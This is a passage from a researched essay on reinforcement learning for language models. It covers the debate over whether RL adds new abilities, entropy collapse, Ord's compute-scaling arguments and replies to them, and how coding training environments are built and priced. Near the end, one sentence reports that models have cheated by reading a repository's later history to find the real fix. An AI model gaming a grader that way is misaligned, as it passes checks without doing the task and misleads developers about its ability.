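| Training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Unseen problems from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH-500, an easier set | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

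After RL training, the model was four times as likely to solve a training problem on one attempt, but the share of training problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a test on only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned about as high a probability to the RL-trained model's answers as to the answers the base model was most likely to write.

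However, large-k scores can rise through distillation, in which developers fine-tune a model on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. This answers the objection that pass@k can't detect a new ability. But distillation requires a stronger model, so developers can't use it to improve the strongest model in the world.

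Even if the base model does set a ceiling, the RL-trained models were well below it. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one, pass@1 on unseen problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Their training also used only about 460,000 attempts (450 steps of 1,024 each), less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. They suggested that more training, better exploration, or tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce abilities that their experiments did not.

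### Entropy collapse

Pass@256 fell, but it would have stayed level if RL had only made rare successes common. The drop is partly due to entropy collapse, a narrowing of the range of solutions a model tries. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability.

Suppose a model attacks a geometry problem with algebra on 60% of attempts and with a geometric construction on 5%, and both methods work. In a group of 8 attempts, about five will use algebra, and two times in three none will use the construction. Training makes algebra more common, so the next group is even less likely to include the construction. Over thousands of problems, the model can almost stop using the rarer method, and it then fails on problems that only the construction would solve.

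*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of RL training, recorded this loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In the usual units, that is like going from a 95-to-5 choice between two tokens to a 99-to-1 choice. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with lower entropy tend to give less varied answers, and that severe entropy collapse is associated with less reliable confidence.

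Lower entropy, meaning less random output, explains only part of the RL-trained model's decline in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues came a month later in *ProRL* (2025), where Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged RL does expand the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two papers. It argues that early training mostly exploits solutions the model already favours, which can narrow its range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it again.

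Later evidence for prolonged training is positive but modest. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under scoring that ignored formatting. The same paper examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. The base model got them wrong only when it always took the likeliest token. When it sampled its answers, its average success rate was 23.5% and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so these were not hard cases.

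Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most ordinary RL training goes to problems where it can't raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in a group of 8 attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so its pass@256 is already nearly 100%. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1, but it can only hurt pass@k at large k, by narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. Pass@256 could rise only through problems with no success in the group, and GRPO gets no training signal from those.

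The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the problems, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Repeating the same problems did not help, so the content of the longer training matters.

Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved, so the total fell. A flat or falling pass@256 can therefore hide gains. When the team trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. This was possible because they gave every failure a score of −1 and didn't subtract the group's mean. Training made the failed answers less likely, which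 left more probability for other answers.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as unsolvable. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 43% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems before reinforcement learning. The gains from the team's finished method were also uneven. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, it rose by at most 0.4 percentage points.

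Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger effect by adding a little help from a teacher model. They had the model being trained attempt each problem 256 times to find problems at or just past its limit, chose 20 of these, and had the teacher write out the reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, ran ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain comes from the teacher, as in distillation. But the method used only a few dozen worked examples, so human experts might be able to write them where no stronger model exists.

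RL seems to add more in areas that pretraining covered less thoroughly. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested vision-language models on spatial tasks that the base model effectively never solved, however many attempts it made, and RL produced working solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that studies with artificial tasks, such as the number game Countdown, have also found substantial gains in pass@k. The evidence for a ceiling on what RL can add comes mostly from mathematics and programming, which pretraining text covers thoroughly.

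Theory gives only limited support to the idea that the base model sets a ceiling on what RL can achieve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that algorithms of this family make no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers. But a language model gives every token some probability, so a correct answer is always possible, though it may be too rare to find. Training on easier problems can also change how often the model succeeds on harder ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes experiments in which models appeared to learn, through RL, how to combine skills from pretraining. Whether they can learn completely new skills this way remains unclear.

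### The few choices that RL changes

RL may do more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely under the base model, even where pass@256 stays level. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, where RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They first sharpened the base model without training it, using a sampler that draws answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This recovered about 18% of the gain from RL on an easier benchmark and none on the 2024 AIME. The sampler's answers hit the length limit or became repetitive more often than those from ordinary sampling, so a better sampler might recover more of the gain.

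The researchers then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the models disagreed about the most likely next token, they used the RL-trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, which was nine-tenths of the gain from RL training. These replacements changed most of the text that followed, and answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra inference compute.

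Some of the borrowed choices look trivial. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, was enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%. But copying a reasoning model's visible habits mostly failed. The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, and when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write it at places chosen by a simple rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. RL had apparently taught the model when to stop and check, which the rule could not reproduce.

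At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the RL-trained model but not over the base model. The RL-trained model had lost much of its variety. In 16 attempts, it began its solutions in about 3 different ways, compared with nearly 16 for the base model and 10 for the combination. So the choices RL taught were more useful than the RL-trained model's pass@256 suggests, though the experiment doesn't show that RL created any new line of reasoning.

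### Lucky guesses and long chains

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Language models guess better than that, so a high score at very large k can overstate what a base model understands. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends values of k between 2 and 32. The choice of k can affect whether RL appears to add new abilities. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the RL-trained model still led by more than 8 points at k = 64.

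Guessing doesn't explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the grade-school problems that the base model solved least often, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, they found one for 5 of 6. Programming showed the same pattern, and a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. But an earlier paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), examined correct answers that a model had reached only once in many attempts, and found that 16% came from a plainly wrong method.

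*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. People can't read millions of attempts, so another language model judges the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in solutions. The judges mostly responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and did not reliably detect faulty steps. Results that rely on this measure deserve little weight until the judges improve.

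On long tasks, RL can give a model an ability it lacked in practice by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the proof. The model will succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If RL raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. RL can build this reliability gradually. At 90% per step, a 20-step proof succeeds 12% of the time, which is often enough for training, and as the model becomes more reliable on short proofs, it starts to succeed at longer ones often enough to train on those too.

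Real errors are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them. Still, whether RL creates abilities or only strengthens them matters less as tasks get longer. The benchmarks in this debate mostly use problems that a person can solve in minutes or hours, while superintelligence would require work sustained over much longer periods.

### The mathematical results of 2026

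In 2026, AI systems answered mathematical questions that nobody had answered before. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof about the equations that describe fluid motion. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. This dispute over which version of the problem the prize covers doesn't affect whether the proof is new.

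It is less clear how far the system got by itself. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied accessing the pair's private data but could not rule out that anonymised usage data had helped to improve its models. It also reports that no evidence proves the model was trained on their private work.

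OpenAI's October manuscripts are better evidence, because they contain too many results for all of them to depend on one pair's drafts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems given to the model, or roughly 9%. A model that had only recombined published answers could not have produced them. The full system, with its pretraining, later training and inference compute, can therefore go beyond what people have written down, at least in mathematics, where a program can check the work.

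How much of this is due to RL is not public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model and doesn't describe its training. Willison records that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited an earlier success to advances in general-purpose RL and in scaling inference compute. In that case, an experimental model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching gold-medal level. However, those problems already had human solutions, and the model was a different one.

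Inference compute also played a large part in 2026. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the Navier–Stokes agents worked for about 88 hours. A system with a proof checker can make many attempts and keep the one that works, so even rare successes are useful. A base model with the same time and the same checker might have found some of these proofs, but OpenAI hasn't published that comparison. This seems unlikely for the longest proofs, because a model that makes frequent small errors would almost never finish one.

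## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Premise 2 of the argument is that gains continue as RL compute grows. Gains could continue but become unaffordable if each step took ten times as much computation as the last. In two essays from late 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL on language models was approaching that point. One essay covers how little information a model gets from each attempt, and the other how slowly scores rise as RL compute increases.

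### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord measures the information a model gets from training in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model is shown the correct next token every time it makes a prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. Later in training, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, so each token supplies only about 3 bits. Ord checks this against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about a trillion parameters. Those parameters can hold about 30 trillion bits, and the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so it could store roughly 3 bits per token.

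A pass-or-fail grader gives one verdict per attempt, however long the attempt was. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, each term is 0.5 and the verdict carries 1 bit, the maximum. At 2%, a success carries about 5.64 bits and a failure about 0.03, so the average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits.

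Ord guesses that models used about a million tokens per attempt on the hardest tasks they could manage in 2025. These were research-engineering tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded at half of them. One bit per million tokens is a three-millionth of the information that pretraining supplies per token. At a 2% success rate, pretraining supplies about 21 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning does.

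Attempts at easy tasks also provide little information. At a 99% success rate, a pass-or-fail result provides only 0.08 bits on average, and long projects need at least 99% reliability at every step.

The coding company Cursor reports this problem in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the final reward is a poor guide to where an attempt went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint. This gives feedback on every token of the faulty message, much as pretraining does.

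Ord acknowledges that rewards can be richer, for example by giving partial credit, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that providing richer rewards by having models grade intermediate reasoning also uses inference compute, which leaves less of a fixed budget for making attempts.

### What a bit is worth

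R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits of information about whether its answers were right, one for each attempt during RL. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining supplied about 30 trillion bits, nearly six million times as many. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during RL, partly through longer thinking. This suggests that some bits are much more useful than others, since so few would otherwise have made no visible difference.

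Ord accepts that the information from RL and from pretraining isn't equally useful. Whether an attempt succeeded always bears on the task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use to anyone. His count of the information is also an upper limit on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than its depth. If so, RL would keep producing strong results on the tasks developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger GPT model. Whether he is right depends on how far skills carry over to other tasks, which is premise 4.

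A low information rate does not imply diminishing returns either. Suppose RL always needed a million times as much compute per bit as pretraining. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, its scores would start to rise much later, but just as steeply. The slope is lower only if the information per unit of compute keeps falling during training, as it does when attempts get longer. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number made so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many attempts. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts, their slope against the logarithm of compute is then half what it would be if attempts stayed the same length.

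### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of the model's accuracy on AIME against RL compute and against inference compute, each on a logarithmic axis covering about a hundredfold range. Ord compared the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At about half the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute.

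A chart from the launch of o3 shows the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's. This is nearly the same slope as in the earlier results.

As a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by some factor improves performance as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor. Ten times the RL compute helps about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord tested this on o3, which had about ten times o1's RL compute, and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar on tests of software engineering and science. This supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

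Ord then estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump from one numbered GPT model to the next. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites two estimates, one from work on board games, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. That is three tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many for the same gain, so a GPT-sized jump would take six, or a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute.

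This last figure is much less certain than the slopes, because it comes from multiplying two rough exponents. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold steps as inference, instead of twice as many, it would be about 30,000.

### Why RL was cheap at first

A method with such poor returns could still be a bargain while it was a tiny part of the training bill. In Ord's example, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 times the cost of pretraining to 1.1 times. The same arithmetic becomes much less favourable as RL's share grows:

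| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute before and after a tenfold increase in RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord estimates that by November 2025 the industry had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost nearly a million times as much. Scaling up that much from the 200,000 chips that trained Grok 4 would take a million new data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

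Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point. He expected that 10 or 100 times more RL would bring perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains would no longer be cheap. The main way left to use more compute would then be to let models think for longer, which users pay for with every question. He thinks the gains RL has already brought also depend on longer thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, did only a little better than its predecessor when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of its advantage came from thinking productively over about 30 times as many tokens.

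### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, answered Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that adding inference compute is often cheaper than more RL for tasks a model can already solve that way. But RL also lets a model do some tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. A comparison on AIME, where both kinds of compute raise the score, leaves out this benefit.

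Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure poorly supported. Ord read his slopes from a small number of points on charts with unlabelled axes, and training details can change a slope greatly. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of its costs, and algorithms and tasks have probably improved considerably since. Epoch AI cites, for example, the study by Khatri and colleagues, whose best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. That experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over to their scale. If it did, doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so a rise that needed 10,000 times more RL compute would need only 100 times more.

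The third part of the reply is that thinking for longer is getting cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. The true trend may be slower, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

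These savings weaken Ord's claim that high inference costs will persist, but they don't make the strongest models cheaper at release. If a new level of ability needs 1,000 times more inference compute, costs that fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year will take three to four years to offset the increase.

### The ScaleRL study

The charts that Ord used come from models whose training OpenAI has largely kept secret. Khatri and colleagues published a controlled study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they had it make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 other problems from the same collection, and recorded the average pass rate. After a rapid early rise, a saturating curve described the results well:

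R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R is the pass rate after an amount of RL compute C, and the curve depends on four other numbers:

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that midpoint.

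The table below shows two invented recipes, both with a starting pass rate of 0.2 and an exponent B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The second climbs more slowly, with a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours, but has a higher ceiling of 0.7.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
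| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

With the first recipe, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, but going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only about 3. A developer who compared the recipes at only 1,000 hours would choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, when they raised the maximum length of an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher score in the end.

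The finished recipe, ScaleRL, combines the choices that worked best. It was tested in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. That curve levels off at a pass rate of 0.645. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, was fitted to the same points and predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 1.0. A developer can therefore use a short run to estimate where a long one will end, which removes much of the risk from an expensive run.

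The most useful finding for premise 2 is that the ceiling can be raised. In early comparisons, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generate attempts and the programs that train on them round numbers slightly differently, and the extra precision removed a mismatch that had been disrupting training. Part of the apparent limit of RL was therefore due to rounding. Larger batches of attempts and a different formula for the updates also raised the ceiling, while other changes mostly affected how fast the model approached it. A larger model did better still, passing the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute that the smaller model used.

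### What a plateau means

A pass rate can't exceed 1, so on a fixed set of problems it has to level off however capable the model becomes. A flattening curve therefore doesn't show whether the model's ability is flattening too. ScaleRL's curve levelled off at 0.645, so the model still failed about a third of its attempts when more training had almost stopped helping.

The most likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues held the model and the problems fixed, and increased compute by repeatedly training on the same problems. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *IsoCompute Playbook* that saturation should be expected under those conditions. They used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to find the best way to divide a total number of attempts, which is the product of the problems in each batch, the attempts at each problem and the number of updates. As the total grew, the best number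 of attempts per problem rose and then leveled off. On their easier problems it settled at 512, and even 2,048 attempts did not help further. Extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones.

Companies can avoid such a plateau by changing the problems. When Cursor found that Composer 2.5 was solving most of its training tasks, it selected and created harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model. RL compute is then useful only while suitable tasks remain, which is premise 3.

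Another way to avoid a built-in plateau is to use a measure with no maximum. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), using two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, that generate new levels automatically. They compared agents on the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the wins into Elo ratings. The average game score was hard to predict from smaller experiments, but Elo rose by a steady 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would score higher on about four levels in five. In Craftax, the trend held well enough to guide a run 100 times larger than most of the experiments it was based on, and that run set a record of 54.0% on the game's benchmark.

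These agents are small networks that learn one game from scratch, so the result is little direct evidence about language models. But it shows that the same training can appear to stall or to advance steadily, depending on the measure. Zheng and colleagues also warn against assuming that every environment has such a law. In Craftax, the best model size shrank as compute increased over part of the range.

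Microsoft AI (2026) reports similarly steady gains for a language model, MAI-Thinking-1. It describes the model's RL system as built for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", and shows results on the 2025 AIME and on a hard set of programming problems. Log-linear means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. This supports premise 2 over the length of the run. Ord found the same pattern in OpenAI's charts, and objected to how much compute each gain requires.

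### Better base models gain more from RL

How much a given amount of RL buys also depends on the pretraining before it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this with chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, then used GRPO on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations they derived a joint law:

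score = f(pretraining loss) + g(model size, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The pretraining loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions. The first term is the score a model reaches with a reference amount of RL compute, and it was higher for models with a lower loss. At the largest amount of RL compute, ranking the models by loss or by score after RL gave almost exactly the same order. The second term is the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL compute, and it was larger for models that had seen more games. The team found the same two patterns when it trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

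A company that neglects either pretraining or RL therefore gets less from the other. Cursor has seen part of this effect in a commercial product, where reducing the pretraining loss improved the model's performance after RL, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. RL does not affect the pretraining loss, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so a developer can use it to measure the quality of a base model before spending anything on RL.

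Shen and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL does poorly when it starts from a weak pretrained model. As the budget grows, RL should get a larger share. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%, and the fitted law gives about 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are for pass@1. On pass@16, larger models gained almost nothing from RL, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute.

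The study doesn't establish whether scores have a ceiling, because most of its runs ended while scores were still rising. A saturating curve fitted only to that rising part can't show where scores would level off. Likewise, a company whose RL runs are still producing gains can't tell from the curve alone whether a plateau is near.

### How companies divide their compute

RL's share of training compute has grown quickly since R1-Zero, whose RL used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor found that coding ability kept improving, most of all on hard tasks. Because pretraining was fixed, Cursor was moving down Ord's table, and it still found the next increase in RL compute worthwhile.

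By December 2026 this was no longer unusual. Nathan Lambert, who researches the later stages of training, judges in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) that, on balance, RL now uses more compute than pretraining, much of it to generate attempts. He gives the example of Beam, a model from the company Reflection. Its pretraining used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for just under four weeks. Its RL used 10,500 of them for four weeks, at least 1.7 times as much chip time, and produced more than 100 million attempts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero. In an earlier talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert compared the position of researchers outside the large companies to that of pretraining researchers in early 2023, when cost was starting to shut them out.

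RL's share of chip time overstates its share of the computation, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and at 5% to 20% in RL. If Beam's chips ran at 25% and 10%, respectively, its RL would have taken about two-thirds as many operations as its pretraining, or 40% of the total. That would not be far above the shares that Shen and colleagues found best for much smaller models.

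Denain and Wu also show that the final training run is a small part of what a company spends on computing for research and development. Its share was about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. This gives a company more room to scale up RL than Ord's table suggests. If the final run takes 10% of the research budget and half of that is RL, a tenfold increase in RL would make the final run 5.5 times as expensive but raise the whole budget by only 45%, provided that the experiments didn't grow too. A second tenfold increase would quadruple the budget. The budget therefore has room for about one more tenfold increase, which fits Ord's forecast of another jump or two.

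Ord's limit applies to compute, and much of the progress since his essays seems to have come from using compute better. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Ord had estimated that pretraining OpenAI's earlier reasoning models took about 10²⁵. The comparison is rough because it involves two companies, but it suggests that models became much stronger by 2026 with less than ten times the computation.

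## Where the training environments come from

Extra RL compute helps only while suitable tasks remain, so the argument also depends on premise 3, that developers can build enough environments with graders they can trust. An industry has grown up to supply these environments.

### Inside a coding environment

Many coding environments start from a real repository, which holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Suppose an open-source calendar program once rejected 29 February in every year. A volunteer fixed the bug and added two tests. One checks that the program accepts 29 February 2024, and the other that it still rejects 29 February 1900, because 1900 was not a leap year. A builder can turn this episode into an environment with one task:

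- The starting state is the repository as it stood just before the fix. It sits inside a container, a sealed-off software setup that a computer can create and delete quickly.
- The actions are commands that list, read and edit files or run programs.
- The task's prompt describes the bug and asks the model to fix it.
- The grader runs the volunteer's two tests and all the older ones. It gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

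One attempt might go like this:

1. The model reads the prompt and writes a command to search the code for "February". The container runs the command and returns the names of two files.
2. The model opens the first file, finds a table that gives February 28 days, and changes the number to 29.
3. It runs the older tests. One fails, because the program now accepts 29 February 2023.
4. The model restores the table, writes a proper leap-year rule and runs the tests again. They all pass, and it ends the attempt.
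5. The grader adds the volunteer's tests, which the model has not seen, and runs everything. All the tests pass, so the reward is 1.

Another attempt might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. It would pass the 2024 test, fail the 1900 test and earn 0. Each attempt gets a fresh container, so all of them start from the same state. According to Kourabi and Patel, Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 instances at once. The builder also has to hide the repository's later history, because models have cheated by looking up the real fix there.

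Environments for office work take more work to build. In a copy of Excel, for example, the starting state is an open spreadsheet of raw sales data, and the actions are clicks, keystrokes or direct commands to the program. The task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. The copy of the program is the expensive part, but one copy can host hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task. Builders can also combine copies of several programs, such as a messaging program, a browser and a code editor, so that a simulated colleague can interrupt the model halfway through a job to ask for a change.

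### Suppliers and prices

Most of this business happens under private contracts. In January 2026 Epoch AI published a study by Barber and Denain, who had gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them. Their figures come from people with something to sell or a budget to protect, but several interviewees independently gave similar ranges for the price of a task:

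| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Most single tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| An exceptionally complex software task | about $20,000 (rare) |

Suppliers charge four or five times as much for material they agree not to sell to anyone else. Many tasks can share one copy of an app, so a $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Website copies are cheap by comparison, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

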